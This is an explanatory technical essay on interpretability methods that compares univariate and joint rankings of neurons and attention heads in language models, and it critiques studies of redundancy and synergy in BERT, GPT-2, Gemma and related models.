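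Because the probe includes covariances, it can reject copies and use suppressors. Each value of the attribute has its own covariances, so the probe could even use an XOR pair, although a greedy search is unlikely to find one.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the method to multilingual BERT in 36 languages. On average, about 35 neurons captured most of the information the probe could extract about an attribute. In English, just two neurons largely separated past from present tense.

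The probe's main weakness is that it assumes activations are normally distributed, and real ones often aren't. Its estimate of the information in a set of neurons sometimes falls as neurons are added, although the true information can't fall. In fastText, an older system that represents each word by a fixed list of numbers, the researchers found two neurons informative about grammatical number in Portuguese that their probe had missed because the pair didn't fit a normal distribution. The latent-variable method also makes greedy selection practical, because it trains one set of probe parameters that works for any combination of neurons.

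### Ranking by weights

The other joint ranking comes from Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* Like L1 regression, it ranks neurons by the absolute size of their weights in one linear probe, but the probe has an extra penalty. It minimises

prediction loss + λ₁ × Σ |wⱼ| + λ₂ × Σ wⱼ²

Dalvi and colleagues add the second penalty because L1 alone tends to keep only one neuron from a highly correlated group.

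Suppose a probe needs a total weight of 3 on a signal that ten neurons copy exactly. The L1 penalty is the same however the probe divides this weight among the neurons. The L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is 9 if one neuron has all the weight but only 0.9 if each has 0.3, so it favours using all ten.

This keeps the copies in the probe but can lower all their ranks. A neuron with no copies and a weight of 0.5 would rank above all ten, even if the signal they share is much more important. A low weight can therefore mean that a neuron is uninformative or that it has many copies.

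### Which neurons predict best

Antverg and Belinkov tested nine languages and 13 attributes in layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT. Not every language has every attribute, so there were 156 configurations, such as Spanish gender in layer 2.

Earlier studies had usually tested each ranking with the probe that produced it, which made it hard to separate the quality of the ranking from that of the probe. Antverg and Belinkov instead tested every ranking with both the normal-distribution probe and a linear probe. They also tested random rankings and reversed ones, which put the supposedly worst neurons first.

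In only about half of the configurations, every proper ranking beat the random one and the random one beat every reversed ranking, regardless of the probe. In many of the others, the normal-distribution probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe did with its own best neurons. Sometimes the opposite happened, because the normal distribution fitted the activations badly.

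Part of the normal-distribution probe's success came from memorising words. To measure this, Antverg and Belinkov gave each word a random label and tested how well each probe learned the labels. The normal-distribution probe learned them better, so its high accuracy on real attributes is weaker evidence that the chosen neurons represent those attributes.

Comparing rankings within the same probe removes this problem. The linear probe did better with the greedy ranking than with the ranking from its own weights for small sets, but worse for larger ones. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that greedy selection misses more of the good sets as the sets grow, and that it undervalues neurons whose activations aren't normally distributed. Mean difference did reasonably well, but usually worse than both.

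*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compares neuron rankings by how well a linear classifier predicts parts of speech from the top-ranked neurons in BERT. With 30 neurons, accuracy was 92% for mean difference, 95% for a ranking by the weights of a probe with only the squared penalty, and 81% for random neurons. With 100 neurons, the figures were 96%, 98% and 92%. The linear classifier may favour the weight-based ranking, which also comes from a linear classifier. The loss in accuracy from using mean difference is modest, as in Pythia, where it fell slightly behind joint selection at eight neurons.

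### Which neurons change the output

To find out which neurons the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed the highest-ranked neurons and let the remaining layers predict the word. They counted a change as successful if the new word had the same lemma (dictionary form) but a different value of the attribute, as when "sleeps" becomes "slept". If "sleeps" became "and", that would show that the neurons affect the output, but not that they affect tense specifically.

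They first tried setting the neurons to zero, which had almost no effect. In layer 2, they could usually zero about 400 of the 768 neurons without increasing the model's errors. When they zeroed more, the model mostly produced common words or meaningless punctuation.

They then shifted each neuron towards its average for the other value:

new activation = old activation + α × (average for the new value − average for the old value)

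The coefficient α is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest-ranked.

For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences changed the gender and kept the lemma in 37% of predictions, and caused errors in another 12%. Zeroing the same 50 neurons produced no successful changes and caused errors in only 1%.

Antverg and Belinkov could run this test only in English, Spanish and French, because it requires software that identifies lemmas and attributes. They report 24 configurations for multilingual BERT and the same 24 for XLM-R, another multilingual model. For each, they give the success rate at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping much. The averages of those results are:

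| Ranking | Success, multilingual BERT | Neurons shifted | Success, XLM-R | Neurons shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 25% | 59 | 20% | 51 |
| Weights | 21% | 93 | 20% | 79 |
| Greedy selection | 16% | 91 | 9% | 90 |

In multilingual BERT, mean difference had the highest success rate in 19 of the 24 configurations. The weight-based ranking did best in the other five, including all three for English tense. In XLM-R, the two did about equally well, although mean difference needed fewer neurons. Greedy selection, which gave the best small sets for prediction, was the worst at changing the output in both models.

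### Does redundancy explain the difference?

Redundancy could explain why neurons that predict a label well are poor at changing the output. Suppose ten identical neurons each have an activation of 1 for feminine words and −1 for masculine words, and a later neuron adds them up. For a feminine word, the total is 10. Shifting one neuron to −1 leaves a total of 8, so the later neuron still indicates feminine. Shifting all ten gives −10. Greedy selection would choose one of the ten and then neurons that carry other signals, while mean difference would rank all ten at the top.

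Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Greedy selection avoids copies most strictly and had the lowest success rates. Its lists for different languages also varied a lot, and rarely overlapped as much as those from mean difference. The mean-difference lists for Spanish number and French number shared 70 of their top 100 neurons in layer 7, compared with about 13 expected by chance. If several neurons are nearly interchangeable, small differences in the data could decide which one a greedy search picks.

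However, the test also favours mean difference by construction. It shifts each neuron in proportion to its mean difference and gives the highest-ranked neurons the largest coefficients. For an attribute with two values, no other ranking can shift the activations further in total than mean difference does. A suppressor with a mean difference of zero wouldn't move at all, so any place it takes in a joint ranking is wasted in this test.

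Large activations may matter too. Antverg and Belinkov didn't rescale the neurons before ranking them by mean difference, so this ranking favours neurons whose activations vary a lot, and these may affect many aspects of the output. In the eight-text table, a coefficient of 8 would move neuron A by 16 and the more accurate neuron B by only 6. If a later neuron gave both the same weight, A would affect it more. Mean difference also caused more errors unrelated to the attribute than the other rankings did, as we would expect if it selects neurons with broad effects.

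The large coefficient makes redundancy a less complete explanation. In the ten-copy example, shifting a single copy by eight times its mean difference would change the total from 10 to −6, enough to reverse the gender without changing the other nine. Antverg and Belinkov tried maximum coefficients from 1 to 12 and found that low values changed the attribute less often. That fits the idea that unshifted neurons keep indicating the old value, but it also means that the chosen coefficient partly compensates for the copies left unshifted.

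The XLM-R results don't settle whether redundancy is the main reason for the success of mean difference. Antverg and Belinkov suspect that XLM-R is more redundant than multilingual BERT, because its important neurons overlap more across attributes. If redundancy were the main reason, mean difference should probably have had a larger lead in XLM-R. Its lead over greedy selection was about ten percentage points in both models, and its lead over the weight-based ranking disappeared in XLM-R.

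A fairer test would give every ranking the same total shift. A researcher could then compare the full mean-difference list with a version that leaves out neurons whose noise closely matches that of a neuron already on the list. If the shorter list changed the output less often, the omitted neurons would be contributing to the full list's effect.

Agreement between rankings can't replace such a test. Fan and colleagues scored six methods by how much each one's top neurons overlapped with the others', assuming that neurons chosen by many methods are more informative. Mean difference had the highest average overlap, 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and greedy selection had the lowest, 0.09. But a method that avoids redundant neurons will overlap less with methods that include them, even if its sets are better for prediction.

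### How redundant BERT's neurons are

Before this comparison, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, had measured redundancy directly in BERT and XLNet, a similar model from the same period. Each model has 13 layers of 768 neurons, or 9,984 in total, counting the initial word representations as a layer.

They grouped neurons by correlation, ignoring whether it was positive or negative, and kept one random neuron from each group. They then trained classifiers on the remaining neurons. They could remove 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% in XLNet without lowering the average accuracy across a range of language tasks.

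These figures don't mean that 85% or 92% of the neurons were near-copies. Dalvi and colleagues defined the distance between two neurons as 1 minus their absolute correlation and allowed distances of up to 0.7 within a group. Two neurons could therefore be grouped together with a correlation of only 0.3, which means that one explains just 9% of the other's variance. A random 15% of the neurons might also have done well, since random sets of several hundred neurons were often nearly as good as selected ones in later models.

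With a stricter limit of 0.3 (correlations of about 0.7 or more), around 95% of the groups contained only neurons from the same layer or neighbouring layers. This is partly expected, because the residual stream carries activations from one layer to the next.

Dalvi and colleagues also used a weight-based ranking to look for a small set of neurons for each task. To keep at least 97% of the original performance, BERT needed 290 neurons for tagging parts of speech and 750 for dividing sentences into phrases. After further training on the task itself, it needed only 10 to recognise questions with the same meaning.

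From this they conclude that at least 92% of the neurons are redundant for any one task, but they count irrelevant neurons as redundant too. They also extracted only one sufficient set per task, so we can't tell whether the remaining neurons include several other sets that work equally well or almost nothing useful.

### Detecting AI-written text

The September 2026 study *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* compares ranking neurons one at a time with selecting them jointly on a newer problem, detecting AI-written text. For each of six text generators, it uses 7,500 texts, half written by people and half by the generator. It records the activations of 9,216 neurons across 12 layers at the marker that BERT places at the start of each text.

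The joint method fits an L1-regularised probe to all the neurons and keeps those with non-zero weights. The univariate method scores each neuron by its own AUC and keeps those above 0.7 or below 0.3 if the result is statistically significant.

| Generator | Chosen by AUC | Chosen by L1 | Chosen by both (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 491 | 74 | 64 |
| MPT | 784 | 61 | 43 |
| LLaMA | 308 | 64 | 45 |
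| Mistral | 238 | 58 | 38 |
| GPT-2 | 86 | 85 | 15 |
| Cohere | 38 | 72 | 17 |

The study reports an overlap of 0.05 to 0.19 between the two sets and concludes that the methods choose largely different neurons. Overlap here is the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set. But for four generators, the overlap is low mainly because the AUC sets are much larger. The last column, calculated from the reported overlaps, shows that most of the L1 neurons for these generators also passed the AUC test. For GPT-4, the highest possible overlap given the sizes of the two sets was 0.15, and the study measured 0.13. This fits the idea that L1 selects a few representatives from a large pool of individually informative neurons.

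The results for GPT-2 and Cohere were different. For GPT-2, the univariate and L1 sets were almost the same size but shared only about 15 neurons, so L1 relied mostly on individually weak neurons. Some of these could be suppressors, or many weak signals could add up. For Cohere, the univariate ranking chose only about half as many neurons as L1.

The study suggests that a few highly informative neurons carry the signal for Cohere, but elsewhere calls that signal diffuse. The second description seems more likely. Cohere's texts were the hardest to detect, so fewer neurons would reach an AUC of 0.7. The set sizes also depend on arbitrary settings, since a lower AUC threshold or a weaker L1 penalty would let in more neurons.

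A probe retrained on only the neurons that L1 chose in at least 12 of 15 runs did well.

| Generator | Consistently chosen L1 neurons | Accuracy with these alone | Accuracy with all 9,216 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60 | 97.2% | 98.8% |
| LLaMA | 48 | 96.0% | 98.6% |
| MPT | 52 | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Mistral | 45 | 93.4% | 97.1% |
| GPT-2 | 60 | 91.3% | 95.9% |
| Cohere | 62 | 86.5% | 90.5% |

It is unclear whether the AUC sets would do better or worse. The study also tested the original probe after replacing all the neurons outside a set with their averages, and reports that this lowered performance by 0.03 to 1.06 percentage points for the L1 sets. But for each of the six generators, it gives the same figure for the opposite experiment, in which it replaced the L1 neurons and kept the rest. Its other results imply that keeping only the consistently chosen L1 neurons lowers the original probe's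 performance by about 2 to 8 points.

The AUC figures may have the same problem, because a loss of only 0.28 points would be surprising after averaging out all but 38 of 9,216 neurons. So the comparison doesn't show that the smaller L1 sets predicted as well as the larger AUC sets.

Replacing the L1 neurons' activations with their averages lowered the probe's score by at most 0.11 points for five generators and by 1.06 for Cohere, so the remaining neurons must carry nearly all the information needed to predict the label. Yet giving a human-written text the L1 activations of an AI-written one changed the probe's prediction 10 to 16 times as often as doing the same with random neurons. The prediction still changed for only 1 to 8% of the texts, because the probe also used more than 9,000 unchanged neurons.

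The output in this experiment comes from the probe trained to detect AI-written text, not from BERT. The results show that the L1 neurons influence the probe, but not that BERT uses them for anything related to detecting such text.

### Recovering the neurons a sparse probe leaves out

A sparse probe tends to leave out duplicate neurons, even if a later layer of the model averages all of them. Gurnee and colleagues warn that sparse probing can therefore miss important neurons, and say that finding them all requires iterative pruning.

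One way to do this is to select the strongest neurons, remove them from the candidates, and select again from what remains. The researcher repeats this until a new probe does no better than one trained on shuffled labels, then combines the selected sets. Adaptive thresholding removes the weakest neurons instead.

Take the earlier group of ten copies with a noise correlation of 0.9, plus the weak neuron with independent noise. A probe limited to two neurons would go through these rounds:

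| Round | Neurons selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one copy and the weak neuron | 86.8% |
| 2 to 5 | two copies in each round | 84.8% |
| 6 | the last copy | 84.1% |
| 7 | none left | 50% |

The first round gives the best pair for prediction, and the six rounds together recover all 11 neurons. If accuracy had fallen to 50% in the second round, only the neurons chosen first would have carried the signal. A long plateau instead shows that many other sets of neurons can replace them.

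This would also separate the redundant neurons from the irrelevant ones among the 92% that Dalvi and colleagues set aside, because redundant neurons would appear in later rounds, while irrelevant ones should appear only by chance.

Repeated selection with a linear probe would still miss a balanced XOR pair in every round. If one suppressor cancels noise in several detectors, removing it in the first round makes the remaining detectors look weaker than they are. Later rounds are also more likely to select neurons that merely correlate with the label, such as ones that respond to a text's topic.

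The final list therefore contains candidates, and the researcher still has to intervene on them to find out which ones the model uses. Changing whole groups together makes more sense, since changing one neuron at a time can miss redundant ones.

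## Ranking attention heads by synergy

Most of the examples of synergy so far were constructed, and the comparisons on real models usually filtered out synergistic neurons before testing. Some researchers have tried to measure synergy directly in trained networks. In small image classifiers, the label became easier to read from single neurons as training went on. In language models, the components that interact most synergistically seem to lie in the middle layers. But the method used for language models gives each component a single score, so it has some of the same problems as a univariate ranking.

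### How many neurons someone has to read

In their 2022 study of networks with only a few activation levels per neuron, Ehrlich and colleagues used PID to ask how many neurons someone must read together, on average, to get a piece of information about the label. For each part of the decomposition, they count the fewest neurons that provide it. Information available from neuron 1 alone, or from neurons 2 and 3 together, counts as 1, because one neuron is enough. Their "representational complexity" averages these counts, giving larger parts more weight:

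C = Σ (size of part × fewest neurons that provide it) / I(all neurons;Y)

If C is 1, single neurons provide everything. If C equals the number of neurons, no smaller set reveals anything.

| Code | C |
|---|---|
| Four labels, with one neuron for each | 1 |
| Four labels as two binary digits, with two copies of each digit | 1.21 |
| Sixteen labels as four binary digits | 1.67 |
| XOR of two neurons with eight levels each | 1.89 |
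| Parity of three such neurons | 2.83 |

These values depend on the shared-exclusions measure of redundancy. It counts part of the information in the second code as synergy, even though each digit can be read from one neuron. For two neurons with one digit each, Bertschinger and colleagues' measure would give exactly 1. Shared exclusions gives only 1.42 for the XOR of two on/off neurons, not far above the 1.21 it gives for two separate digits. The scale works better for neurons with more levels.

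Ehrlich and colleagues trained a seven-layer network to recognise handwritten digits, with three successive layers of only five neurons each. Over 20 training runs, complexity (C) fell during training and was lower in later layers. In a larger network that sorted photographs into ten classes, C stayed level for about ten passes through the data and then fell close to 1. When the researchers made the digit network output a binary code with a C of 1.46, the hidden layers still ended below that value, so the fall doesn't just reflect an output layer with one neuron per class.

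This is some evidence that training for classification tends to produce codes a univariate ranking can find, at least near the output. But the layers had only five neurons, because computing a full PID for six or more is impractical.

A sample of five neurons from a larger layer can't reveal interactions among more than five neurons, and information that looks synergistic within the sample may be available from a single neuron outside it. Ehrlich and colleagues prefer to combine neurons into groups of d and treat each group as one variable. The true complexity then lies between the measured value and d times that value. With 4,096 neurons in five groups, d would be about 819, so this range would be too wide to be of much use. *Shannon observables* (2025) proposes average measures of redundancy and vulnerability that avoid the full decomposition, where vulnerability is how much information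 disappears when particular variables are removed. It applies these measures to an image classifier and an autoencoder.

### What an attention head does

Research on large language models has mostly measured attention heads instead of neurons. An MLP neuron processes one token at a time, whereas an attention head moves information between tokens. For the current token, the head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, for that token and each earlier one. The more closely a token's key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that token. The head then uses these weights to average a third list, called a value, across the tokens, and the model adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream.

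Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, reduced each head's output to one number, its length:

activity = √(sum of the squared outputs)

The researchers gave models six kinds of prompt, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another. For each prompt, they recorded every head's activity over a 100-token response.

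The length of a head's output shows how strongly the head writes to the residual stream but not what it writes. The outputs (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have a length of 5, although they push later layers in opposite directions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using only the length is a simplification.

### The time-lagged decomposition

For each pair of heads, the researchers ask how much the two activities at one token reveal about the same two activities at the next:

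I(X₁,X₂ at token t; X₁,X₂ at token t + 1)

An ordinary PID of two variables has four parts. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) applies the same division to both the present and the next step, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts. One of these is information that only head 1 carries now and both heads carry at the next token.

The head ranking uses two of the 16, persistent synergy (synergy that remains synergy) and persistent redundancy (redundancy that remains redundancy). Suppose two heads are each active or silent at random, like coin tosses, but whether they match stays the same from one token to the next. Neither head alone predicts anything about their next activities, but together they provide 1 bit, all of it persistent synergy. If the heads instead always matched and never changed during a response, the bit would be persistent redundancy.

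According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), the study defines redundancy as the smaller of the two heads' individual amounts of information about the target. *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014) shows that many definitions of redundancy reduce to this one for a broad class of normally distributed systems. The definition doesn't account for whether the two heads are correlated. If two heads with independent activity each provided 0.3 bits, their redundancy would still be 0.3 bits. The study's own methods section gives Williams and Beer's formula, which has a similar weakness. A "redundant" head in this ranking therefore does not necessarily duplicate another head.

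### From pairs to one rank per head

The remaining steps turn the pairs into a ranking:

1. Average each pair's synergy and redundancy over the prompts.
2. For each head, average the synergy over all the pairs that include it, and do the same for redundancy.
3. Rank the heads by synergy, and separately by redundancy.
4. Subtract each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank.

If a model has 100 heads and 100 is the highest rank, a head ranked 90th for synergy and 20th for redundancy scores 70.

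These scores always add up to zero across a model, because both sets of ranks contain the same numbers. Some heads will therefore look synergistic and others redundant even if there is hardly any synergy anywhere. The ranking can show that one layer is more synergistic than another, but not that a layer has more synergy than redundancy.

### Synergistic heads in the middle layers

In Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the highest-ranked heads are in the middle layers, while heads in the early and late layers rank as mostly redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found the same pattern in models from the Llama and Qwen families. They also found it in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where they measured "experts", separate blocks of neurons that the model switches on only for some tokens.

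In saved versions of Pythia 1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used nearly the same score on Qwen3-8B while it solved school mathematics problems, and also found the most synergistic heads in the middle layers. When they measured only the MLPs, synergy changed more gradually across layers and strengthened towards the later middle layers. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) uses a different measure and reports that heads differ more from one another in the middle layers than in early and late layers. This supports the claim that middle layers have less redundancy, but dissimilar heads don't have to be synergistic.

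Riedl and Rosas recommend comparing such rankings with a null model, meaning data that keep everything except the relation of interest. For activity over time, a researcher can cut each head's recording into blocks and shuffle them separately from the other heads' blocks. This keeps most of each head's own pattern over time but breaks its relation to the other heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare trained with untrained networks, but they report no such shuffling. Without it, we can't tell how much of the measured synergy would appear between unrelated heads.

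### What happens when researchers disrupt these heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues first switched off heads in order of rank, starting with the most synergistic, and compared this with five random orders. They measured how much the model's next-token predictions differed from the intact model's. Both versions read the same text, written by the intact model, so early differences could not build up. Starting with the most synergistic heads changed the predictions more than the random orders did.

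They then added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most with noise in these heads, less with noise in random heads, and least in the most redundant heads. Zhang and colleagues found the same order when they removed heads from Gemma 3 12B.

A third experiment trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs for each choice of heads. With reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its answers, training the most synergistic half gave the best accuracy on MATH. Its average was about 1.4 standard deviations above the average for a random half and 5.0 above the average for the most redundant half. These figures compare the gap with the variation between runs, so they don't measure how many more problems the model solved. When the model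 learned from worked solutions instead, the three choices did not differ significantly.

Riedl and Rosas describe the synergistic heads as causally necessary for abilities that require integration. I think this goes beyond the evidence, because the groups of heads also differ in depth. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, the redundant ones are mostly near the first and last layers, and the random ones come from all layers. If middle layers matter more for mathematics for a reason other than synergy, all three experiments could have produced the same results. A better control would compare the synergistic heads with less synergistic ones from the same layers.

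The small effect of disrupting redundant heads is also harder to explain than it looks. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say it is expected because redundancy makes a system robust. That explanation applies when one copy is removed and the others are left intact, but here the noise affected a quarter of all the heads at once, which should have damaged many of the copies too. Perhaps enough copies survived, or perhaps what the heads shared, such as a tendency to become more active at punctuation, didn't matter for mathematics.

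Removing redundant heads together can have a large effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) groups heads into communities using only the model's weights, then removes them by replacing their outputs with averages. It measures the effect on induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In GPT-2, removing a whole community revealed redundant heads that researchers miss when they look for induction heads individually. The study repeated the test on six models.

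### Redundant triples in GPT-2 and BERT

In May 2026, a study reported redundancy among groups of three heads, which a method based on pairs can't measure. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, treats heads as players in a game. After several simplifying assumptions, the theory requires only the entropies of the heads' outputs, alone and in combination. The value of a triple is then

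I(X₁;X₂|X₃) − I(X₁;X₂)

The measure for three heads is negative if knowing the third head reduces the information that the first two share, which indicates redundancy. Bouchaffra found negative values for every triple measured, including those in the first layers of GPT-2 and BERT. One triple in GPT-2 had a value of −5.403.

The result depends on how Bouchaffra simplified the heads' outputs. The study replaces each attention pattern with a record of which tokens received the most attention, and estimates the entropies from 500 mathematics problems. If a head's record is different for every problem, its estimated entropy is ln 500 = 6.215, the maximum for 500 examples. (These values use natural logarithms, so 1 unit is about 1.44 bits.) Any two such heads will appear to share 6.215 units, because each record identifies the problem and therefore the other head's record. Three such heads would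 get a triple value of −6.215 even if they were unrelated.

Bouchaffra reports that nearly all pairs in BERT's first layer have a value of about 6.215. The GPT-2 triple fits the same explanation if two of its heads are at the ceiling and the third, which Bouchaffra describes as more predictable, has an entropy of 5.403. The negative values therefore probably result from having too few examples for such fine activation levels, and they are very weak evidence that the heads are redundant.

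The study also removed the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 after removing random heads. This shows that the score is useful for making the model smaller, but not that it detects redundancy. A head's score is its own entropy plus half of the information it shares with each other head in its layer, so sharing information raises the score. If the other 11 heads are at the ceiling, the score is 6.5 times the head's own entropy, so the ranking depends only on each head's own entropy.

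### Synergy over time and synergy about a feature

The synergy in the Gemma ranking describes how two heads' activities predict their own next values. The calculation uses no label, so this synergy is different from the kind that a ranking of neurons for "is French" can miss.

A pair of heads can have synergy about a label without having synergy over time, and vice versa. Suppose a text is French when exactly one of two heads is active, but the heads' activities at one token give no information about their activities at the next. The pair then has 1 bit of synergy about the label and none over time. The earlier pair, whose heads keep matching or keep differing, has 1 bit of synergy over time, but that synergy may be unrelated to any feature a researcher cares about.

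The head ranking therefore doesn't show how often univariate rankings miss a feature. Ehrlich and colleagues' measure comes closer because, unlike the head ranking, it uses a label, but it works only on tiny layers.

### Losing the partners

Averaging each head's synergy across its pairs also turns a joint measurement back into a list of separate scores. Suppose a model has 201 heads, and two of them have 1 bit of synergy with each other and none with any other head. Each has an average synergy of 1/200 = 0.005 bits. A head with 0.01 bits of synergy with each of the remaining 198 heads has nearly twice that average, so it ranks higher.

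Even if both heads in the strong pair rank highly, the list doesn't show that they work together. A researcher who keeps the top 20 heads could keep one and drop the other, and the one kept would then be useless for whatever the pair does jointly.

The ranking isn't good at excluding copies either. Two identical heads have the same synergy with every other head, so they get almost the same score and rank next to each other. Their redundancy with each other is only one of the 200 values in each head's average, so it barely lowers their ranks.

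Subtracting the ranks also hides how much synergy and redundancy a head has, just as S − R does for a pair of variables. Riedl and Rosas make a similar criticism of O-information, a popular measure that gives only the balance between redundancy and synergy. In response to the objection that simpler measures are enough, they say that such measures are useful but mix different kinds of information, and that PID helps researchers interpret these measures even when calculating PID takes too much computation.

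Rosas also co-authored the Gemma study. According to the guidelines in the later paper, this kind of ranking cannot detect interactions among more than two components, and causal claims require an intervention. Ehrlich and colleagues had already warned that studies of pairs can miss a lot early in training, when their own networks had high complexity.

The full table of pairs, before averaging, still records each head's partners. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use this table to draw networks of heads, and find that the redundant connections form separate clusters while the synergistic ones link heads across the whole model. A researcher could also use it to look up a head's strongest partners.

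Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, keep the partners and also measure synergy for a particular task. They replace a component's activity with activity from other inputs and record the loss, meaning how wrong the model's answer becomes. For components i and j, they calculate

loss with only i intact + loss with only j intact − loss with both intact − loss with neither intact

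If the loss is 0 when both heads are intact and 1 otherwise, the result is 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1, which indicates synergy. If either head alone is enough to keep the loss at 0, the result is 0 + 0 − 0 − 1 = −1, which indicates redundancy. Aghilar and colleagues repeat this calculation with different sets of other components intact, because two heads may interact only when a third is working. In a three-way parity code, the pair's result is 0 when the third component is replaced and 0.5 when it is intact.

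Researchers applied the method to ten GPT-2 heads involved in working out which of two people a sentence refers to, and separated redundant backup heads from synergistic pairs. Ten heads have 1,024 possible combinations, so they could test every combination. A model with 201 heads has about 3 × 10⁶⁰, so a researcher would first have to choose which heads to test.
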